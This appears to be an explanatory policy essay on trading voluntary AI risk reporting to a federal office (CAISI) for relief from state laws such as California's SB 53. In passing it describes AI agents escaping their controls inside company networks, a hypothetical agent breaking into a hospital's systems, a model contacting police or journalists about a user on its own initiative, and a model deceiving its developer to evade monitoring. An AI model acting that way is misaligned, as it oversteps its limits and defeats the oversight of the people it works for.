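# Voluntary AI risk reporting to the US federal government in exchange for relief from state law

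## Reporting AI risks to government, and how federal law overrides state law

No US federal statute requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the government what those models can do, or to report when one causes or nearly causes serious harm. Some states, starting with California, have begun to require such reports. In 2025, OpenAI and several other developers proposed voluntarily sharing information about their models' risks with a federal office in exchange for a federal exemption from state AI safety rules.

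### What a developer knows and a government does not

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Such a company works with a model for weeks or months before releasing it. Its staff monitor the training, test the model before they add the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and keep logs of what AI agents have done on the company's computers. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish about it.

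*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the result as "a public problem in private hands". The government has the duty to protect national security, but the companies have the technical knowledge. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, reports that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and usually high-level and sanitized. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026, a model much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier ones, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

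A developer cannot easily tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, because the facts needed to judge it are classified. For that reason, Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the federal agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. Testing therefore benefits both the developer and the government. But when an incident occurs, such as an AI agent escaping its controls inside a company's own network, the company may be the only party that knows.

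Early warning is useful because defenses take time to build. Egan and colleagues point out that cheaper and foreign models tend to show a capability soon after a frontier model does, so a government that learns of it early gains time to patch systems or prepare a medical response.

### Four kinds of information

People on both sides of the debate use "information sharing" to mean four different things, and an offer that includes a lot of one may include none of another.

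Government testers with access to a model can ask it their own questions. Developers often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can measure everything the model is able to do, including what the safeguards would block. But testers learn only about what they think to ask, and access doesn't show them what the model has already done inside the company.

Test results are existing measurements, usually made by the developer, of traits such as a model's skill at hacking or its tendency to misbehave. Companies publish some of them in documents called model cards or system cards, and decide when to do so. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report its systems' capabilities publicly. Egan and colleagues note that when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later, it published a brief card three weeks after the launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than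 a month after it. Published results can also mislead when other companies have not released comparable ones. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4, when prompts encouraged it to take initiative, would often try to contact the police or journalists about a user's serious misconduct. The disclosure drew criticism, and then further tests showed that other leading models sometimes did the same, so the other companies' silence had not been evidence that their models were safer.

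General risk information is knowledge about hazards that need not concern a particular event, such as a new way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards, a method of corrupting training data, or a technique that a hostile group has started to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, runs a channel for sharing this information. Its presentation at a federal workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describes the sharing as continuous and multidirectional.

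The same presentation defines an incident report as a formal, one-way notice from a company to a designated government authority, sent within a fixed time, that a qualifying event has happened. The report publicly or privately links the company by name to a failure. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, calls the events that trigger such a notice "critical safety incidents". Federal agencies use the term "control incident" in their October 2026 guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has imposed. Actions that an outsider induced by planting instructions in what the agent reads do not count as uninstructed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an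 incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal reporting duties and to share details of control incidents and near-misses voluntarily.

The Forum advises governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This is sensible, because an engineer who fears that describing a flaw will open an investigation may well keep quiet. But when sharing is separate from reporting, a company can cooperate fully in testing, pass on every hazard it learns of, and never report an incident. If a state gives up mandatory incident reports and the federal government gains better model access in return, that access is not equivalent to the reports.

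### The federal office at the other end

The developers' proposals focus on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards and is not a regulator. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change to CAISI on June 3, 2025. NIST (2025) confirmed that month that the office would stay within NIST and be the industry's primary government contact for testing.

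CAISI's name changed again in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Documents from before that autumn use the older name.

The office depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and evaluations focused on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI cannot demand a model, order a company to hand over its logs, fine anyone or hold up a release. Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points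 out that nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to heed it, and that no statute then defined its responsibilities.

In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government therefore had power to act, but that power did not belong to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the model went offline. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among advisers and officials close to the president.

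CAISI's agreements with companies began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the institute test models before release. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It did not name Meta. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement covers testing before and after release, research, and information-sharing in support of "voluntary product improvements", but it does not mention incident reporting. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer.

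The office is also small. Congress provides $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the total for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more than three times the staff and roughly six times the money, or eight times if the American loan is excluded. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Egan and colleagues estimate that CAISI needs $59.2 million a year and 100 employees to do its job properly; IFP estimates $84 million. Both estimates come from advocates and cover more than receiving reports, but the office would still need staff to read and interpret the reports it receives.

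CAISI's leadership has been unsteady too. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics quoted in the article fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

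Another concern is that the public may not learn what CAISI learns. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. NIST's list of releases does include a mid-August entry on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the October incident guidance, so AP's statement in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is somewhat overstated. Still, state officials have no assurance that a risk disclosed to CAISI will reach the state.

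### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can override a state one. This is called preemption, and the rules for cars are an example.

Under the federal car safety statute, once a national standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, a state may regulate that aspect only with an identical standard. For example, a state cannot make carmakers install better brakes than the national standard requires. This is called *express preemption* because the statute's text explicitly displaces state law. The national standard is also a *ceiling*, a limit that states may not exceed. The same passage makes an exception for cars that a state buys for its own use. A state may require better brakes on its police cars, so for those cars the national standard is a *floor*, a minimum that leaves stricter state rules in place.

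*Conflict preemption* does not require such words. It applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law would obstruct what the federal law is meant to achieve. Alexis Geier was hurt in a crash in a 1987 Honda and sued the company under local law for not fitting an airbag. Federal rules let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, because the Transportation Department wanted a mix of them on the road. The car safety statute preserved ordinary injury suits in general terms, yet in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four, reasoning that a duty to fit airbags would have defeated the mix. In 2011 the Court let a similar suit go ahead over a lap-only seat belt in a Mazda minivan. The federal rule had again given carmakers a choice, but the Court did not think preserving it was an important aim of the rule.

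Conflict preemption requires a federal rule and depends on that rule's purpose, which courts can disagree about. A voluntary agreement between CAISI and a developer imposes no legal requirements, and it is hard to see how a state's reporting law could make the agreement impossible to keep. Developers who want relief from state law in return for voluntary reporting therefore need someone with the power to grant it expressly.

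Congress could enact an express ceiling that bars states from regulating frontier AI but places no federal duty on developers. Egan and colleagues, who are wary of overregulation and want the federal government to lead on national security risks, warn against this. They argue that broad preemption without a robust federal framework to replace the state rules would leave critical gaps in national security and stop states from trying different approaches.

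### Why the question arose in early 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, leaving only voluntary reporting.

Commentators and industry representatives counted up to 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024. Critics say that figure relies on a very broad definition of "AI-related", and it covers bills, not enacted laws. The industry complained less about the current burden than about the prospect that fifty legislatures might write fifty sets of rules for one product, which small companies would find hardest to follow.

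California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's attorney general, who could have sued violators. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and the bill would have reached any company doing business there, so one state came close to setting rules for nearly all frontier AI development in the United States. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in part that the federal government should set such rules.

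Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a test based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not dispute that California could regulate frontier models, and the state did so a year later with SB 53. When the new administration asked for advice on its AI plans in early 2025, developers had defeated one state bill and could expect others. OpenAI submitted its proposal that March.

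Anyone who has to judge such an exchange needs answers to these questions, and it helps to take them in order:

1. What exactly did the developers offer, which of the four kinds of information does the offer cover, and what did they ask for in return?
2. Which duties in state law would lapse, and does anything in federal law already do the same work?
3. Who can lift a state's law? Congress, the president, a federal agency and the state itself do not have the same powers.
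4. Would a developer report an incident that could cost it customers, a lawsuit or a product launch, if it could lawfully stay silent?
5. What happened in other industries that relied on voluntary reports?
6. What terms would make the promise enforceable, and do the federal bills of 2026 contain them?
7. Had the arrangement been in force during a real incident, who would have learned what, and when?

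## Reading the offer: what developers proposed in 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the answers, lists 10,068 of them. OpenAI sent its answer on March 13, two days before the deadline, signed by Christopher Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. Most of the fifteen pages concern export controls, copyright, energy and government purchasing. The proposal to exchange voluntary reporting for relief from state law takes up little more than a page, under the heading of preemption.

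That page is easier to understand next to a letter that OpenAI had written the summer before.

### The 2024 letter against SB 1047

On August 21, 2024, days before the California legislature passed SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, objected that the bill would put state offices in charge of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although federal agencies have the expertise on those risks. Kwon argued that if states competed for the same scarce experts, every agency would end up with less expertise. Kwon also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American developers and that some might leave California. Kwon suggested that states instead work on bias in hiring, deepfakes, and building data centers and power plants.

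At the time, President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and OpenAI praised it. The company had also endorsed a Senate bill that would have given the US AI Safety Institute statutory backing. Kwon closed by comparing AI with the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mainly regulates, and wrote that AI needed to be regulated the same way.

By March 2025 Trump had revoked the order and Congress had let the bill drop. OpenAI still opposed state rules but no longer asked for federal rules to replace them. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that the company had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier and now wanted a narrow, voluntary framework that would override state rules.

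### The preemption page, clause by clause

Lehane proposes that the government receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", in exchange for giving the private sector relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. "Learnings" could mean anything from a test score to a full account of a failure. Lehane does not say who would decide what is "appropriate" for the government to receive.

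The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement with the president's AI adviser, the "AI czar", perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government, an office that draws on experts from the security and economic agencies. Developers would not have to find the right person in each agency, and the government would receive reports in one place. This is also the part of the offer that the administration came closest to adopting, when it turned the institute into CAISI three months later. That change did not depend on giving companies relief from state law.

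Lehane then lists six things the federal government would be able to do. It could test models on the secure premises of federal agencies and learn from developers about hazards and useful capabilities, with companies of any size taking part "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". It could compare American models with foreign ones and check the foreign ones for back doors. It could coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding them against national security risks. It could also give companies tools and classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and Chinese economic espionage.

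Of the four kinds of information lumped together in this debate, only access to models plainly fits these clauses. Lehane described the deal the same way in an interview carried by Insurance Journal. Companies would voluntarily work with the institute to review models, and their incentive would be skipping "the state stuff", which Lehane expected to be much worse than anything federal. Test results and news of hazards might come under "learnings", as might an incident report if a company chose to send one.

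The fifth clause offers inducements to companies that joined: "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security projects, fewer obstacles to their own security work, and strong protections for the information they shared. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, thought it took some nerve for a company to propose government business as the reward for cooperating with the government. The protection of information deserves more attention than the contracts. Companies will not hand over trade secrets or descriptions of unpatched weaknesses if a competitor can request the file, so any working scheme needs some protection. But Lehane leaves its extent open. It could stop only the public from reading a report, or it could also stop Commerce from passing the report to a state attorney general or using it in an investigation. Each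 of these restrictions would need its own justification.

The sixth clause would give participating companies "liability protections including preemption" of state regulations that focus on frontier model security. Lehane concedes in a footnote that only Congress can grant this relief. His only example of such a regulation is SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

This clause is much narrower than the sentence at the top of the page. The 781 bills covered every subject that legislators connected with AI, including some, such as biased hiring software, that have nothing to do with frontier model security. Someone negotiating over this text would have to find out whether OpenAI meant the clause or the broader sentence. The word "including" also implies liability protections beyond preemption of regulations, and Lehane complains on the same page about "state-based liability regimes". The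 protections could cover ordinary injury suits, like Alexis Geier's against Honda, or only the penalties in bills like SB 1047. Under the first reading, a person whom a model had helped to harm might lose the right to sue the developer under state law, while the second would leave that right intact.

### What the page leaves blank

All six clauses describe what the government would do, and none describes what a company would have to do beyond taking part. The page therefore contains no deadline, required report, penalty, definition of an incident, or provision for telling the public. SB 1047 had at least set a deadline for reports, named a recipient, and provided for lawsuits against violators.

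Under Lehane's wording, companies get relief for taking part, whether or not they report incidents. Suppose one company joins, lets federal staff test a model once a year, and doesn't report that one of its agents broke into another firm's servers. A second company never joins but reports a similar break-in to the Commerce Department the same afternoon. Only the first company is exempt from state rules on frontier model security. Critics of unenforceable channels would add that it has good commercial reasons not to report.

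OpenAI could have been as exact about what it would report as it was about federal approval of AI software. Lehane wants agencies to approve that software faster, and he gives the length of the current process (12 to 18 months) and proposes six criteria for a quicker one, including a model's rank on recognized tests. In OpenAI's defense, the submission was a comment letter, not a bill. Congress would have to write the statute and could define incidents and deadlines then.

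A better defense is that the relief itself would give the government leverage. If exemption depends on membership, a company that behaved badly could lose both, and the prospect of facing several states' laws might deter misconduct more than a fine would. This could work, but it would need conditions of membership, an official with the power to expel a company, and some way for that official to learn of misconduct. Lehane's page includes none of these, and a company may read "purely voluntary and optional" as a promise that there will be none.

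The government already had some of the cooperation that developers were offering. Meyer observed that most of the leading firms, OpenAI among them, had volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the institute, so Congress would have been giving those two relief from state law for something they were already doing. The case for an inducement is stronger for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which did not sign until May 2026. Offering one in 2025 might have brought them in a year sooner, and might have brought in Meta, which NIST still did not list among the signatories in May 2026.

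The lack of a federal standard puzzled people who might have been sympathetic. Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research institute, told The Verge that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit", as someone who had thought a lot about the subject. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) explains that preemption is common, but OpenAI had not included a national framework to replace the state laws it wanted to preempt. When the car safety statute displaces a state's brake rule, a federal brake standard still protects the buyer, but OpenAI's proposal would put nothing in place of the state's rule. Lehane does mention technical standards that the government and companies would develop together, and a bill could make meeting them a condition of relief, but his text doesn't do so.

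The arrangement would also be unusual because preemption would apply company by company, whereas it normally removes a subject from state control for everyone. A state law would bind one developer but not a competitor that had joined. State officials would need to know which companies had joined, but Lehane does not mention a public list.

### Asking California instead of Congress

Congress had not granted any such relief by the summer, and California was considering new requirements for frontier developers. In an August 11, 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) instead asked the state to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal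 agency, such as CAISI. Developers can adopt the Code's commitments to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

The letter's proposal would have left states with more power than preemption does. Congress can preempt the laws of all fifty states on a subject at once, and a state that wants its authority back has to persuade Congress to restore it. The letter would have left California's law in place and added a safe harbor, a rule that counts a company as compliant if it meets a stated condition. The legislature could decide which agreements qualified, remove one that turned out to be empty, or repeal the safe harbor. Developers outside it would still have to meet all of the law's requirements, and New York could ignore the arrangement. For a state official, this is far better than preemption, and it needs nothing from Washington.

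The condition still has the same weakness as the March page, because a developer can satisfy it just by signing. Lehane does not discuss what California should do if a developer signs the Code and then breaks its commitments. A report under the Code would reach a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, though in Brussels and not in Sacramento. CAISI has announced testing and research under its agreements, but not incident reporting. Because either route would satisfy California, a developer could choose the CAISI agreement and owe nobody a report when something went wrong.

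OpenAI would not have had to do anything new to qualify. Lehane wrote in his letter that the company had announced its intention to sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and wrote that it had signed the Code. The company was therefore asking California to treat steps it had already taken for other reasons as full compliance with a law the state had not finished writing. This is defensible if the steps are good ones, since there is little point in making a company repeat them for each government, and rewarding them might lead slower companies to follow. Lehane also proposed a "California Approach" that would reinforce the other frameworks. He wrote that OpenAI would "be excited to consider" being the first to sign it, but he did not commit the company to signing.

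The letter includes a separate request to exempt smaller developers from state requirements that larger companies are better able to bear. Lehane warned against a repeat of the California Environmental Quality Act, the 1970 law that OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build. This worry is reasonable for broad AI laws, but it applies less to a law with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, since few small companies train models on that scale.

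SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, contains a narrower provision. Its federal-equivalence clause lets California accept compliance with a designated federal reporting standard in place of its own. This depends on the content of the federal standard, and a developer could not meet that standard just by signing a testing agreement.

### What the other companies asked for

Only OpenAI proposed an exchange. Other companies asked for preemption, federal testing, or neither, though people sometimes cite the whole group as support for OpenAI's proposal.

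Google asked for preemption and offered nothing in return. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) asks the administration to support federal legislation overriding state laws that affect frontier models, and calls this "properly a federal prerogative". It favors a unified national framework but gives few details of one. In a separate part about international policy, Google supports voluntary federal evaluations led by the Commerce Department and NIST, but does not connect them to preemption. Under its proposal, developers would have been free of those state laws whether or not they allowed federal testing of their models. Google also opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around safeguards, and argued that developers should not be held responsible for misuse by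 their customers.

The bargain in Google's submission concerns foreign governments. Google wants an international norm of "home government" testing, under which a company that had worked with its own government on a rigorous assessment could sell its model abroad without further official evaluations. OpenAI's letter to Newsom proposes much the same arrangement, with a state in place of the foreign country. In both cases one government would rely on another's work, so its protection would only be as good as that work.

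Anthropic (2025) took nearly the opposite position from Google's, asking for no relief from state law. It wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, build on the testing agreements that companies had signed, and hire people who understand both AI and national security. In support, it cited its own tests of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had found a worrying improvement in the model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed the finding. Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It proposed classified and unclassified channels between developers and intelligence agencies, modeled on the centers through which power companies and banks share warnings about attacks.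 It also urged the administration to encourage companies to disclose more about how they build, test and secure their models.

Even Anthropic did not offer to report its own accidents. The channels it proposed would carry intelligence about cyberattacks and about people, especially foreign actors, misusing models. They would not cover an AI agent that escaped control inside Anthropic's network without an outsider's help. Neither OpenAI nor Google committed to notifying the government of such an event either.

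Meta and Microsoft had other priorities. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's submission, most of which argues for freely downloadable models and against export controls on them. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta warned of the compliance costs of fragmented state rules. Its summary of Microsoft's submission covers electricity, data, deepfake fraud and worker training, and includes no request for preemption. Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which mainly use AI rather than build frontier models, directly asked for federal law to override state law. They are probably not seeking relief from rules on frontier model security, so a bill that satisfied OpenAI's sixth clause would do little for them.

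The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took a harder line on reporting. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argues that reporting requirements are a competitive threat to start-ups, some of which have no lawyer on staff. It calls for the federal government to lead in regulating the market for AI models, and for regulators to punish harmful uses and leave model development alone. States would keep the power to police harmful conduct within their borders. The firm's later roadmap for Congress does include a national standard for model transparency.

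| Submission | Information shared | With whom | Binding on developers? | Relief from state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Access to models for testing; undefined "learnings" | One office under the Commerce Department | No | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security, plus other liability protections, for participants |
| Google | Results of voluntary evaluations | Commerce Department and NIST | No | Preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, with no condition attached |
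| Anthropic | Access for testing; threat intelligence; more disclosure of development and security practices | AI Safety Institute, NIST, intelligence agencies | Not at first; mandatory testing if evidence of critical risk appears | None |
| Meta, as summarized by PYMNTS | None listed | None listed | No duty listed | Complaint about fragmented state rules, without a listed request for preemption |
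| Microsoft, as summarized by PYMNTS | None listed | None listed | No duty listed | None listed |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, for a16z | None | None | No | Federal leadership on models; states keep control of harmful conduct |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also belonged, along with Amazon, to the Frontier Model Forum, which made its own submission on March 14. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supported voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after a model's release, new federal testing sites and more information sharing among security agencies. It did not ask for relief from state law. This omission is limited evidence of what the companies wanted, since an association has to stay within what all its members accept, and this one works on safety practices. Still, the companies were willing to endorse federal testing through the Forum without asking for anything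 in return.

### The developers' reasons

OpenAI gave three main reasons for the exchange, and each of them has something to it.

State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in early 2025. OpenAI cited 781, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, had counted 741 the week before. Nguyen cites MultiState.ai, a government relations firm, which counted 893 bills in 48 states less than 80 days into the year, compared with 734 in all of 2024. Adam Thierer of R Street could think of no other subject on which legislators had introduced 800 bills in 70 days. By August, OpenAI put the number at 1,000. Tech Policy Press reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Senator Ted Cruz at a hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with fifty sets of rules. In TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm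 Forrester, makes the same point and adds that the fifty sets could all look vastly different.

These totals include many bills unrelated to frontier safety. Some dealt with fake intimate images, others with utilities' use of AI during natural disasters, and at least one encouraged schools to use AI to search their libraries for objectionable material. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary that sides with OpenAI, suggests that preemption could eliminate all the pending bills instantly, but most of them would survive under the sixth clause as Lehane wrote it. Citing the totals therefore supports a much broader preemption than the one OpenAI described, for which the number of bills that concern frontier models is more relevant.

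A stronger version of the patchwork argument rests on the fact that a frontier model is a single product, not on the number of state laws. A developer trains the model once, at enormous expense, and cannot sensibly train another for each state. California's SB 1047 would have let legislators whom most Americans cannot vote for set the terms for the whole country. If a second large state then demanded something incompatible, no model could satisfy both. This is a good reason to have one set of rules on how companies build and release models, but a weaker reason to end incident reports, because a company can send the same facts to two offices without changing the model.

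The second reason was competition with China. Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so every burden a state adds helps competitors who will ignore it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released its R1 model shortly before, which Lehane took as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. On this view, even a well-designed state law can do harm, because it slows the companies that obey it while others develop the dangerous capabilities anyway.

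This argument applies to any burden that falls only on American developers, including federal ones. It therefore doesn't show that federal rules are better than state rules, though it helps explain why OpenAI wanted the federal side to be voluntary. Its strength also depends on the size of the burden. The audits and shutdown controls in SB 1047 could plausibly have delayed a release. Reporting an incident takes engineers and lawyers some days and may bring bad publicity, but training can continue in the meantime. Anthropic drew a different lesson from the same Chinese model, R1. In early tests, it found that R1 would answer most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, and it concluded that the government needed more capacity to test both foreign and domestic models.

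The companies' sincerity in making this argument is harder to judge. Ball told The Verge that nearly everyone trying to influence policy in Washington sensed that invoking China was a good way to get attention. Platformer complained that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. That is true of OpenAI on state law, because its August 2024 letter against SB 1047 had already made the patchwork argument. But Kwon also mentioned competition with China in that letter, so the company did not invent the concern for the Trump administration.

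OpenAI's best argument was that the federal government has expertise that states lack. A state health or technology department does not have the classified facts needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, and cannot easily hire people who do. Lehane told Newsom that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do". The Frontier Model Forum and Google both described the federal government's knowledge in these areas as unique. One can take their argument further. A state that demanded detailed test results on weapons would be collecting material that it could neither interpret nor protect properly, and a leak from a state office could do more harm than if the state had never asked.

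All this is a strong case for leaving the judgment of dangerous capabilities to federal testers rather than states, but it doesn't apply to everything in a state safety law. An official usually needs no security clearance to understand that an AI agent got out of a company's network, how long it was loose and whom it affected. A state can also receive notice of such an incident while CAISI tests models under its agreements, without either interfering with the other.

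The record since 2024 suggests that the testing did not depend on relief from state law. All five signatories agreed to testing without it, three of them after SB 53 became law. Developers have their own reasons to want government experts to examine their models, above all that they cannot do the classified testing themselves. They could still withdraw from the agreements, and a legislator who refuses them relief takes some risk that they will.

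## Listing what state law would stop requiring

A legislator deciding whether to grant relief also needs to know what the states would give up. In March 2025 they would have given up very little, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models. California's is already in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as filling a gap the federal government had left.

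### The events a developer must report

SB 53 applies to all frontier developers and places extra duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to report a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, gives four such events:

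1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

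Much depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by working on, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (not counting a fall in a company's share price), in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information already public in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

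Three of the four events involve harm that has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt as a result. If an AI agent escaped a company's network, broke into a hospital's billing system and did $3 million of damage without injuring anyone, the company would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the company to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company would make the initial judgment of whether this had happened.

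The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to earlier drafts to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Several business groups still opposed it or wanted further amendments, though the committee noted that some may not have had time to update their positions.

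### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police rather than Cal OES. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the confidential portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use. The form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident arose from the company's own internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

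The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define "discovering." A company that spent a month working out whether a model's deception showed a materially increased risk could argue that the 15 days started only at the end of that month.

Large frontier developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries matter when weighing an exchange because they can cover a model that the company never releases or describes in a model card. CAISI can test such a model only if the developer agrees.

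The remaining duties concern what companies tell the public. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

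By contrast, SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The federal government can therefore already learn of an incident from California, without offering companies relief from state law, if the state chooses to share the report.

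The public will get only summary information. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due that day. The attorney general must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed.

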